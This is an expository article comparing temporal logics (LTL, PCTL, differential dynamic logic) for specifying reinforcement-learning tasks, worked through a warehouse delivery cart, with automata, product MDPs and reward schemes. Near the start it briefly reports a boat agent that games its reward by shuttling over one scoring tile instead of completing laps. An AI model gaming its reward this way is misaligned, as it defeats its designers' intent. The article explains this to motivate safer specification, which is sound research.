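# Temporal logics as specification languages for reinforcement learning: LTL, PCTL and differential dynamic logic compared

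## Policies, rules about time, and why forbidden states are not enough

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Usually the reward alone defines the task. Some researchers instead state the task, or the safety rules around it, in a formal logic, which is a language with an exact grammar and exact truth conditions. In such a language, one can write that something must always hold, must eventually happen, or must happen with a certain probability. Three of the logics in use are linear temporal logic (LTL), probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) and differential dynamic logic (dL).

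The motive for specifying tasks in temporal logic is that rewards are easy to get wrong. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, give the example of a simulated boat that earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses a little for going the wrong way round. The designers wanted the boat to complete laps, but the agent learned to shuttle back and forth over a single arrow tile. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such failures to using the same number both to define success and to guide the learner towards it. For a warehouse robot that carries boxes, somebody must decide how large a collision penalty should be relative to a delivery bonus, and when to give each, even though the task itself is just "eventually reach the target, and always avoid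 obstacles".

### Markov decision processes, policies and labels

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a delivery cart in a warehouse, the state might be the floor square it occupies and its battery level. The action "drive north" might move the cart one square with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1, when the wheels slip.

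A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy looks only at the present state, while a history-dependent one may use everything that has happened so far. Either kind can be deterministic or can randomise. Once somebody fixes a policy, no choices remain in the model, only chance, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. For a memoryless policy π the chain has the same states, and its probabilities are averages over the policy's own choices:

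P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

If the cart's policy in some square is to drive north or wait with equal probability, and driving north succeeds with probability 0.9, the cart moves one square north at the next step with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A history-dependent policy also gives a chain, over pairs of a state and the policy's memory. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and the chain assigns probabilities to sets of runs, so the probability that the cart ever enters the stairs has a definite value for each policy.

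Formulas refer to states through labels, also called atomic propositions, which are basic facts such as "on the stairs" or "at shelf A" that are true or false in each state. Bansal points out a practical benefit of labels in a shorter overview, also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function is defined for one particular set of states and actions, but a formula over labels can be reused in a different warehouse once someone marks which squares there are stairs and shelves.

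### Rewards, discounting and Q-learning

In the standard setting, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, but it also has a side effect, which Jothimurugan and colleagues show in a four-state MDP. From the start state, one action leads to the goal or a dead end, each with probability 0.5. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise stays there. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at the goal.

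The gamble has an expected discounted return of γ/(2(1−γ)), and the patient policy has one of εγ²/((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 these come to 4.5 and about 0.74, so a reward-maximising agent gambles. Yet the patient policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and the gamble reaches it only half the time. This discounted reward is therefore the wrong objective for a designer who wants the goal reached eventually, however long it takes.

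The way to find a good policy depends on whether the transition probabilities are known. If they are, no trial and error is necessary. Value iteration, for example, starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly replaces it with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action achieves, using the known probabilities, until the values settle. If the probabilities are unknown, the learner can only sample, by putting the system in a starting state, trying an action, seeing which state follows, and repeating. An agent that keeps taking the gamble in the example will find that it reaches the goal about half the time.

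Q-learning is a standard method for the unknown case. It keeps a table with an estimate q(s, a) for every state and action, meaning the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it shifts one entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max_a′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

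The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate toward the new evidence. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the step earned no reward, the best estimate in the next state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new evidence gives a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the estimate moves from 2 to 2.16. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. With a table like this, the estimates converge to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee applies only in the limit. As Alechina and Logan stress, the agent also tries unsafe actions while it learns, which is harmless in a simulator but can cause harm in a warehouse.

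### Five rules for a delivery cart

Suppose the warehouse's owner wants the cart to keep these rules:

1. Never enter the stairs.
2. Enter a crossing only if a signal has been given since the last crossing.
3. Visit shelves A and B again and again.
4. At every moment, have at least a 0.95 chance of reaching the charger within 10 steps.
5. Never be closer to a person than the braking distance.

Rule 1 is a state restriction because it forbids certain states regardless of what came before. A list of the stair squares is enough to specify the rule, though not to enforce it. The other four rules cannot be specified by listing forbidden states.

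The crossing rule allows a cart that signalled ten seconds ago and is now waiting at the kerb to go, but not one that arrived without signalling. Both carts are in the same square with the same battery level, and the state doesn't record whether they signalled, so any list of forbidden states must treat them alike.

Forbidden states cannot express the shelf rule either, but for a different reason. A cart that parks forever on a permitted square enters no forbidden state, yet it never visits a shelf. No finite part of a run can break the rule, because a cart that has not visited shelf A for a month can still go there tomorrow. The rule requires the cart to keep returning to the shelves forever, which is a property of the infinite run as a whole.

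These differences are older than reinforcement learning. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) classified statements about running programs by how many distinct moments they must mention. "At every moment, the cart is off the stairs" mentions one and is called an invariance. "After every moment there is a later one at which the cart is at shelf A" mentions two and is called an eventuality. The crossing rule mentions three: the entry, the earlier signal, and every moment in between, when the cart must not have entered another crossing. Pnueli's example of a property that needs more, about four, was fairness in an operating system (user B should not get a resource ahead of user A, who asked first).

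The probability in the charger rule is calculated under the policy the cart is actually following, so the rule requires the cart to return to the charger often. A weaker reading would only require the cart to stay in states from which it *could* reach the charger with probability at least 0.95. That version reduces to a state restriction, which can be found by computing the best achievable probability from every state and forbidding those below 0.95. The stronger reading can't be reduced to a list of forbidden states, because the same square can satisfy the rule under one policy and break it under another that drives away from the charger. A single run can't establish whether the rule holds either, since it shows only whether the cart reached the charger within 10 steps, not how probable that was.

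Rule 5 looks the most like rule 1. If the state includes speed and distance, rule 5 also forbids a region of states and could be put in the same class, but that region comes from physics. A cart moving at speed v with braking deceleration b needs v²/(2b) to stop, which is 2 metres when v is 2 m/s and b is 1 m/s². Suppose the cart is 2.5 metres from a person and its controller makes a new decision every half second. The present state is allowed, but if the controller holds its speed for one more period, the cart will be 1.5 metres away and still need 2 metres to stop. A controller that checks only the present state therefore checks too late. How much too late depends on the equations of motion, on real-valued quantities such as v and b, and on what happens between two decisions, where a step-by-step MDP has no states.

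### Limits on expected cost

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have long had something more flexible than a list of forbidden states. In a constrained MDP, each state and action carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected reward subject to a budget d:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and describes a limit on expected cumulative cost as among the most popular. This form is mathematically convenient because costs add up exactly as rewards do, so an algorithm can fold them into the reward with a multiplier. When the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

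A budget of zero reproduces rule 1 exactly, since an expected cost of zero means that the cart enters the stairs with probability 0. A positive budget doesn't determine the probability of entry. Suppose each step on the stairs has a cost of 1, with no discounting, and the budget is 0.1. One policy enters the stairs with probability 0.1 and leaves after a single step, while another enters with probability 0.01 and gets stuck for ten steps. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, though the first is ten times as likely to enter. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, raise this as the main weakness of expected-cost limits, which do not control the probability of rare, high-cost runs.

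The probability of ever entering the stairs is at most the expected number of steps spent there, so a budget of 0.1 keeps that probability at or below 0.1. But the same budget also rejects a policy that enters with probability 0.01 and stays for twenty steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable cost can imply the limit on probability, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. Discounting weakens the bound on the probability of entry. With γ = 0.9, a single step on the stairs at step 50 adds about 0.005 to the discounted total, so a budget of 0.01 allows a policy that is certain to enter them then.

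A cost budget provably cannot enforce the crossing rule. A policy's expected discounted cost depends only on the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. By a standard theorem, every history-dependent policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected discounted counts. Suppose a cart always signals at the kerb and then crosses, and signalling leaves its state unchanged. Its memoryless counterpart chooses between signalling and crossing at random, with fixed probabilities, so it sometimes crosses without signalling. The two carts have the same expected discounted cost under every cost function on states and actions, so no budget can admit one and exclude the other.

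The discounted sum does not capture the shelf rule, for a related reason. With γ = 0.9, everything from step 100 onwards contributes less than 0.0003 to the sum, so a cart that stops its rounds at step 100 scores almost the same as one that never stops.

Lu and Yi work with a stricter alternative, the chance-constrained MDP, in which the total cost of a run must stay within budget with probability at least 1 − δ. This is closer to the charger rule but still does not express it, because the constraint covers only the probability at the start of the run. For example, a policy might have a 0.04 probability of entering a corridor with no way back, and otherwise go straight to the charger and stay near it. Its chance of reaching the charger within 10 steps is 0.96 at the start but 0 in the corridor, where rule 4 also applies.

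### Adding memory to the state

One objection to much of this is that the states were badly chosen. If the cart's next action depends on whether it has signalled, the state should include that information.

The reply is correct for the crossing rule. A memory with three values, "no signal yet", "signalled" and "broken", can track whether the cart has followed it. A signal moves the memory from "no signal yet" to "signalled". Entering a crossing moves it from "signalled" back to "no signal yet", and from "no signal yet" to "broken", where it stays. Pairing this memory with the cart's original state gives a larger model in which rule 2 is a plain state restriction: never reach "broken". Cost budgets also work again on this model. Jothimurugan and colleagues use a similar case, a trip from s to t and back to s. No reward on the original states and actions can express this task, because the right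 reward along the way depends on which leg the agent is on, but adding one bit of memory to the state solves the problem.

Designing a policy's memory by hand is easy for one rule but error-prone for several. Ten independent rules like the crossing rule have 1,024 combinations of "signalled" and "not yet" between them, and a designer who resets one bit on leaving the crossing when the rule meant entering has changed the rule. Software can instead construct an automaton from an LTL formula. The automaton is a small machine that reads the labels step by step, and its states are the memory that the formula needs. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, note that the best policy for an LTL formula in general depends on history. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable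 Simulation*, explain that a finite memory is enough. Once the state includes that memory, a memoryless policy is sufficient.

Memory helps less with the other rules on the list. For the shelf rule, storing which shelf is due next helps the cart decide where to go, but it does not reduce the rule to a list of forbidden states. The cart may stay in the state "A is due next" for any finite time without breaking the rule, which still requires it to complete the round infinitely often.

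Adding information to the state can make a probability easier to compute. Lu and Yi add the remaining cost budget, and the probability of overspending then follows from a step-by-step recursion, much as ordinary values do. But the 0.95 in rule 4 is still a condition on the futures that branch out from each state under the chosen policy, and a record of the past does not contain those futures. The braking distance also requires an equation of motion, however much history the state stores.

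### Three logics

LTL covers the first three rules. Its formulas are true or false of one infinite run, and it goes back to Pnueli, who wanted to verify programs such as operating systems that are not supposed to halt, and who remarked in passing that the same framework applied to programs for driving robots. (The 1977 version had only "always" and "eventually". The operators "next" and "until", which the crossing rule relies on, are part of LTL as people use it now.)

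Hansson and Jonsson introduced PCTL in 1994, adding probabilities and time limits to an earlier branching-time logic. A PCTL formula is true or false of a state. For example, a formula can express that the probability of reaching the charger from that state within 10 steps is at least 0.95.

dL is a logic for proving claims about programs that mix discrete decisions with motion along differential equations, and it suits the braking rule. Platzer (2008), in *Differential dynamic logic for hybrid systems*, presented it together with a proof method and tried it on a braking problem of a larger kind, the cooperation of trains under the European Train Control System.

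## Linear temporal logic when the transition probabilities are known

To specify a control task in LTL, a designer writes a formula that defines which infinite runs are acceptable. An algorithm then uses the known transition probabilities to find the policy most likely to produce an acceptable run. The designer does not have to decide how much reaching a goal is worth relative to avoiding an accident. Kwiatkowska and Parker survey this approach, which belongs to the field of probabilistic model checking, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. They argue that because the search covers every possible behaviour of the model, while simulation covers only a sample, the resulting controller is certain to meet the specification to the extent that the model is accurate.

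### Formulas for everyday rules

LTL formulas follow a short grammar, in which *a* stands for any label:

φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A label is true of a run s₀s₁s₂… if the first state, s₀, has that label, and ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and") have their usual meaning. The other operators concern later parts of the run:

- X φ ("next φ") is true if φ is true of the run that starts at s₁.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ is true of the run from some state sᵢ onwards, and φ is true of the run from each earlier state onwards.
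- F φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ.
- G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

These operators cover most of the rules that people want to give a robot.

| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Never enter the stairs | G ¬stairs |
| Reach | Get to the charger at some point | F charger |
| In order | Visit shelf A, and shelf B later | F (A ∧ F B) |
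| Respond | Follow every order with a delivery | G (order → F delivery) |
| Repeat forever | Visit shelves A and B again and again | G F A ∧ G F B |

Small changes to a formula can change the task it specifies. F (A ∧ F B) lets the cart visit B before A as well as after, and a designer who wants to forbid the earlier visit must add ¬B U A. G F A means that the cart visits A infinitely often, whereas F G A means that it eventually reaches A and never leaves.

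The crossing rule from the cart's list needs a variant called "weak until". The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to happen at some point, but a cart that never signals and never crosses has broken no rule. The weak version, φ W ψ, is also true if φ simply holds forever. With it, the crossing rule becomes:

(¬enter W signal) ∧ G (enter → X (¬enter W signal))

The first part forbids entering a crossing before the first signal. The second part starts the same ban again after every entry.

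LTL can also express deadlines by repeating the "next" operator, X. For example, "reach the charger within two steps" is charger ∨ X charger ∨ X X charger, where ∨ means "or". An LTL formula cannot contain a probability, so Kwiatkowska and Parker put it in front, as in P≥0.95[φ], which requires the whole run to satisfy φ with probability at least 0.95.

### From a formula to the best policy

Suppose the cart starts at a dock and must choose between two routes, with no way to switch later. The short route passes the shelves at every step, but each pass ends in the stairs with probability 0.1, and the cart can't get out again. On the long route the only danger is at the entrance, where the cart falls into the stairs with probability 0.05. After that it passes the shelves safely at every second step. The task is to visit the shelves forever and never enter the stairs:

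G F shelves ∧ G ¬stairs

Synthesis takes four steps.

One way to translate the formula into an automaton is to track what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For ¬enter U signal, a step with a signal leaves nothing to satisfy, a step with an entry and no signal makes the formula false, and any other step leaves the formula unchanged. The task on the two routes needs an automaton with three states: "waiting", "at the shelves" and "broken". Any step on the stairs leads to "broken", which has no exit. Otherwise, a step at the shelves leads to "at the shelves", and every other step leads to "waiting". The automaton accepts the runs that visit "at the shelves" infinitely often. This is a Büchi condition, and an automaton that uses one is a Büchi automaton.

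**Build the product MDP.** Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. The environment moves at random as before, and the automaton follows by reading the label L(s′) of the new state:

P×((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on L(s′), and 0 otherwise

The warehouse has five positions: the dock, the shelves on the short route, the shelves on the long route, the aisle between two passes on the long route, and the stairs. Combining each position with each of the three automaton states gives 15 pairs, but the cart can reach only five. For example, it can never be on the stairs while the automaton is at "waiting".

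**Finding the accepting end components.** An end component is a set of product states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can remain forever with certainty and get from any state to any other. In a finite MDP, under every policy, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Inside an end component, the agent can visit every state infinitely often with probability 1. With a Büchi condition, an end component is therefore accepting if it contains at least one accepting state. The long route's loop between shelves and aisle is an accepting end component. The stairs form an end component that is not accepting. The short route's shelves do not form an end component, because their only action leads to the stairs with probability 0.1.

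**Maximise the probability of reaching an accepting end component.** This is an ordinary planning problem. The value V is 1 in the accepting end components and 0 wherever the agent can't reach one. Everywhere else it satisfies

V(x) = max_a Σ_x′ P×(x′ | x, a) · V(x′)

where x and x′ are product states. Value iteration or linear programming solves these equations. At the dock, the short route has value 0 and the long route has value 0.95, so the cart should take the long route. A direct calculation for the short route agrees: the probability of surviving n passes is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.005 after 50 passes and tends to 0.

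Without the search for end components, the equations would not determine the values. Inside the long route's loop, they require only that the shelves and the aisle have the same value, and any number satisfies that. Choosing a policy from the values also takes care. If the cart could wait at the dock, waiting would also have the value 0.95, because the long route would still be open at the next step. The cart could then choose a best action at every step and never leave. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that small changes to the standard algorithms avoid this problem.

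The resulting policy is memoryless on the product, so in the warehouse the cart has to remember only the automaton's current state.

As in the earlier four-state example, a discounted reward can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the cart earns 1 for each step at the shelves and γ is 0.9. The short route then has an expected return of γ/(1 − 0.9γ), or about 4.7, and the long route has one of 0.95γ/(1 − γ²), or 4.5. A cart that maximises this reward takes the route on which it is certain to end in the stairs. The order reverses once γ exceeds about 0.91, and a large enough penalty for the stairs would reverse it too. (When the probabilities are unknown, learning algorithms do need a reward, and they can derive one from the automaton.)

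Kwiatkowska and Parker apply the method to a robot on a grid of six squares. Its best chance of ever reaching a goal square is 0.5, by a path through a hazard. If the robot must avoid the hazard and visit the goal infinitely often, its best chance drops to 0.1. To do this, it tries a move that has a one-in-ten chance of taking it to a safe part of the grid and, if the move succeeds, goes back and forth between two squares forever. Such a low maximum is useful to know because it shows that no controller can do better in that model.

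### Why the automaton's choices can spoil the answer

The automaton for the two-route task is deterministic, meaning that in each state, each label leads to exactly one next state. Many formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. The standard example is F G parked, "eventually stay parked forever". A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula. At any point it may move to a second state, which stands for "parked from now on", and that attempt fails if the cart ever moves again. The automaton accepts a run if at least one sequence of such choices succeeds.

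This definition allows the automaton's choice of when to move to depend on the whole infinite run. In the product MDP, the policy has to make the automaton's choices as the run unfolds, without knowing the outcomes of later random transitions.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. Their automaton reads sequences of the letters a and b, and before each letter it must guess which one comes next. Every sequence has a series of correct guesses, so the automaton accepts all sequences and the true satisfaction probability is 1. If a fair coin produces the letters, however, the chance of guessing right forever is 0, so the product gives a probability of 0. Errors of this kind can only make the probability too low, but an algorithm that uses these probabilities to compare policies can still choose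 a bad one.

One remedy is to use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which removes the choices by having only one next state for each label, but needs a richer acceptance condition. The condition is a list of pairs of state sets (I, F). The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits I infinitely often and F only finitely often. For F G parked, two states are enough, "parked" and "moving", with the condition that the run visits "parked" infinitely often and "moving" only finitely often. An accepting end component must now contain a state from some I and none from the F in the same pair.

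A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) keeps the simpler Büchi condition but restricts where nondeterministic choices can occur. It has an initial part and a deterministic part, and all accepting states are in the deterministic part. A run can jump from the initial part to the deterministic part, but never back. In *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, Sickert, Esparza and colleagues construct such automata directly from formulas. In the initial part, the automaton deterministically tracks what the rest of the run must satisfy. Each possible jump corresponds to a guess about which "always" subformulas are true from that moment on. After the jump, the automaton treats those subformulas as true and the other "always" subformulas as false. The remaining conditions are simple enough for the deterministic part to check, and it also checks that the guess was correct.

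In the product MDP, a jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state and leaves the cart where it is. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the formula F G a ∨ F G b. Suppose a and b stand for two parking bays, and a barrier sends the cart to one or the other with equal probability, where it stays. A policy that jumps before the barrier picks the correct bay half the time. A policy that waits until the cart is in its bay always picks the correct one, so the maximum probability over policies is 1, which is correct.

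Sickert and colleagues prove that their automata give the correct maximum probability of satisfaction for every formula and every finite MDP. The proof generalises the parking example. With probability 1, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, and by then it is settled which "always" subformulas hold. Waiting until that point does not lower the probability of satisfying the formula, because the automaton's initial part has kept track of everything that still matters.

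Not every LDBA has this property. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if it gives the correct maximum in every finite MDP. The known examples they list include deterministic automata and those LDBAs that meet certain side conditions. Anyone who takes an LDBA from a software tool therefore has to check which construction the tool uses.

### How large the automata get

The product of an environment with N states and an automaton with m states can have up to N × m states, and the remaining steps take time polynomial in that number. Sickert and Křetínský identify the size of the product as the limiting factor in *MoChiBA*, their extension of the model checker PRISM that uses LDBAs.

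In the worst case, m is very large. If the automaton's states record what the rest of the run must satisfy, each state is an "and/or" combination of the formula's subformulas. With n subformulas there can be up to 2^(2ⁿ) combinations, which is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. A nondeterministic automaton can branch on the alternatives of each "or", so each state only has to record a set of subformulas, and there are at most 2ⁿ such sets (32 for n = 5). *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives translations that achieve the best possible growth rates, which are exponential for nondeterministic Büchi automata and doubly exponential for deterministic Rabin automata and LDBAs.

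So for LTL as a whole, LDBAs are no better than Rabin automata in the worst case, but they are better for a fragment of it. In *Limit Deterministic and Probabilistic Automata for LTL\GU*, Kini and Viswanathan construct LDBAs of exponential size for formulas in which no "until" occurs inside an "always". Deterministic automata can still need doubly exponential size for these formulas. All the formulas in the table above belong to this fragment. The crossing rule does not, because it has a weak until inside an "always", but it belongs to a larger fragment that Kini and Viswanathan treated later.

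In the later work, *Optimal Translation of LTL to Limit Deterministic Automata*, Kini and Viswanathan claim the exponential speed-up only for qualitative questions, such as whether any policy satisfies the formula with a probability above 0. For the two routes, a qualitative answer would be that the task is possible, without the figure of 0.95. They note that the construction by Sickert and colleagues also handles exact probabilities, but can reach doubly exponential size even for very simple formulas.

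Typical formulas are far from the worst case. Sickert and colleagues compared their translator with several others, including Rabinizer, which produces Rabin automata. For a conjunction of three fairness conditions, each of the form G F a ∨ F G b, their LDBA had 9 states and Rabinizer's automaton had 198. An older Rabin translator, ltl2dstar, exceeded its limit of 4 gigabytes of memory or five minutes. Over a collection of 359 formulas, mostly from earlier studies, the totals were much closer, at about 9,500 states for the LDBAs and 10,600 for Rabinizer, and for some formulas the Rabin automata were smaller. The main practical advantages of LDBAs are therefore their smaller size for formulas with deep nesting or many fairness conditions, and their simpler acceptance condition.

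### When the probabilities are known only within a range

Around 2010, control engineers began to use these methods for robots. *Motion Planning and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* appeared at a robotics conference in 2010, followed by *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* in 2011. An obvious objection to such work is that nobody knows precisely how likely a wheel is to slip. If the model is slightly wrong, an answer that is exact for the model may be wrong for the robot.

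Wolff, Topcu and Murray responded with a robust version. As Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, describe it, the method translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and builds the product as usual. It then maximises the worst-case satisfaction probability over all the transition probabilities that the model allows. In the value equation, the agent still picks the best action, but an imaginary opponent picks the least favourable probabilities p from the permitted set:

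V(x) = max_a min_p Σ_x′ p(x′) · V(x′)

If the risk at the entrance to the long route lies somewhere between 0.02 and 0.08, the guaranteed satisfaction probability is 0.92.

Uncertainty can also change which policy is best. Kwiatkowska and Parker let one of their robot's moves succeed with any probability between 0.5 − Δ and 0.5 + Δ. The path that uses this move guarantees a probability of 0.5 − Δ of reaching the goal, and an alternative path guarantees 0.15 − 0.1Δ. The first path is better until Δ reaches 7/18 (about 0.39), after which the alternative is better.

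For tasks that go on forever, a tiny range of probabilities can matter more than a wide one. Suppose the engineers can't rule out a 0.001 risk per step that the cart falls into the stairs on the long route's loop. In the worst case, the cart is certain to fall eventually, and the guarantee drops from 0.95 to 0. A robust method of this kind is useful for such a task only if someone can show that certain transitions are impossible rather than just rare.

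Other researchers have varied what the opponent controls. *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (2012) considers two goals for a robot in a partly unknown environment: maximising the expected probability of satisfying the specification, and maximising the worst-case probability. In *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), an action leads with known probabilities to *sets* of states, and the opponent chooses the state within the set. This suits cases where an engineer knows how often a gripper fails but not where the box will land. The method still ends by finding the region where the agent can win, then maximising the worst-case probability of reaching it.

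### Adding costs

The satisfaction probability does not measure efficiency. A cart satisfies G F shelves whether it passes the shelves every second step or once a week. Ding, Smith, Belta and Rus therefore added a second criterion in *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*. They consider only the policies with the highest possible satisfaction probability, and among these they minimise the expected cost between consecutive visits to a chosen label. For the cart, this could be the battery charge used per round of the shelves. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe another approach, which first computes as large a set of permitted choices as possible and then optimises performance within it.

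Discounted rewards are harder to combine with LTL, because "eventually" has no deadline. Suppose the cart earns a reward for every step it spends at the dock and must also reach the charger at some point. Leaving one step later always earns more and still satisfies the formula, so no policy is optimal. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies this combination. A cost per round avoids the problem, because postponing a round does not reduce its cost.

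## Linear temporal logic when the transition probabilities must be learned

The planning methods described so far need the probability of every transition. A cart in a new warehouse starts without these probabilities, and its owner may not know them either. The automaton can still be built because it depends only on the formula, so the agent only has to learn how the environment behaves. A model-based method estimates the probabilities by counting what follows each action, then plans with the estimates. A model-free method rewards the agent whenever the automaton makes progress and uses an algorithm such as Q-learning to find the policy. Model-free methods run on standard learning software, but several published reward schemes can favour the wrong policy.

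### Estimating the model and then planning

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, count how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and estimate the transition probabilities from those proportions. If the cart has tried the entrance to the long route 100 times and fallen down the stairs 5 times, the estimated risk is 0.05, and their variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.022. After 10,000 tries and 500 falls, the standard error is about 0.002.

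Their algorithm treats a state as "known" once the agent has visited it often enough. The required number of visits depends on the number of states and actions, a time horizon T, and the accuracy and confidence the designer wants. The algorithm builds a product MDP from the known states, with one extra state that represents all the unknown ones, and computes a policy for the next T steps. That policy either has a high probability of reaching an accepting end component or leads the agent to an unknown state. Each visit to an unknown state brings that state closer to being known, so exploration eventually ends.

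The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's chance of success within T steps is at most slightly below the best achievable chance of ever satisfying the formula. The number of samples grows polynomially with the size of the MDP, the size of the automaton, T, 1/δ and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. A longer formula does not increase the number of policy updates. Once the algorithm has learned how the cart moves from a square, it can use that knowledge in every automaton state, because the automaton's transitions are known from the start.

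The horizon T is a restriction because the designer has to choose it without knowing how long the task takes. For most LTL formulas, no such guarantee is possible without extra information of this kind.

The learned model must also show correctly which transitions are impossible. In the earlier example, a 0.001 risk of falling at each step on the long route's loop reduced the satisfaction probability from 0.95 to 0. A cart that takes 1,000 steps on the loop still has a 37% chance of not falling. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) presents a method that, according to Hasanbeig and colleagues, assumes a known lower bound on the smallest transition probability. If that bound is 0.001, 5,000 steps without a fall are strong evidence that there is no risk, because a real risk would go undetected with a probability of at most 0.7%.

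The same paper has features of both approaches. Its algorithm for limited information builds on delayed Q-learning and also looks for end components during learning, because undetected end components can make the values converge to the wrong numbers.

Bozkurt and colleagues object that model-based methods need a lot of memory, which restricts them to small problems. How much memory they need depends on the environment. On a grid of 1,600 squares with five actions, where a move can end in at most five squares, a model has at most 40,000 probabilities. A Q-table for the same grid and a four-state automaton has 32,000 entries. The difference becomes large only when an action can lead to many states.

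### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, derived a reward from a deterministic Rabin automaton. Such an automaton accepts a run if, for at least one of its pairs (I, F), the run visits I infinitely often and F only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues define a separate reward function for each pair:

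ρ = R₊ in I, −R₋ in F, and 0 elsewhere

Their theorem covers tasks that some policy can satisfy with probability 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) restates it as guaranteeing that, for some pair, every reward-maximising policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough relative to the reward. For tasks that cannot be satisfied, Sadigh and colleagues offer only empirical support, from a case study in traffic control.

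Hahn and colleagues dispute the theorem and show that the method may miss optimal policies. Bozkurt and colleagues trace the failures to automata with several Rabin pairs and to end components in which the agent can get stuck without satisfying the formula.

A variant of the parking example shows the problem with several pairs. Suppose a barrier sends the cart at random to a north yard or a south yard, with no way back. The north yard contains bay a, the south yard contains bay b, and the task is to park forever in either one, F G a ∨ F G b. The cart can succeed with certainty by parking in whichever yard it reaches. The automaton has one pair for each bay. The reward for bay a gives the same penalty for every step away from that bay, so in the south yard the cart's total penalty is the same whether or not it parks. The same is true of the reward for bay b in the north yard. Under either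 reward, a policy that fails half the time can therefore be optimal.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) repairs this defect without giving up Rabin automata. It adds the index of a Rabin pair to the state, which increases the number of states only linearly. In games against an opponent, its learning algorithm provably converges to a strategy that solves the task if the discount factor is above some threshold.

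### Rewards from a Büchi automaton

A Büchi condition has no Rabin pairs, so there are no states to penalise. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) therefore starts from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). It uses a generalised form with several accepting sets, all of which a run must visit infinitely often. The task of visiting shelves A and B forever has one set for each shelf.

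The algorithm keeps a list, called the accepting frontier, of the sets that the agent still has to visit. When the automaton enters a set on the list, the agent receives a fixed reward r > 0 and the algorithm deletes that set from the list. Otherwise the reward is 0. When the agent visits the last remaining set, the algorithm refills the list with all the others. A cart that goes back and forth in front of shelf A therefore earns nothing more until it has been to shelf B.

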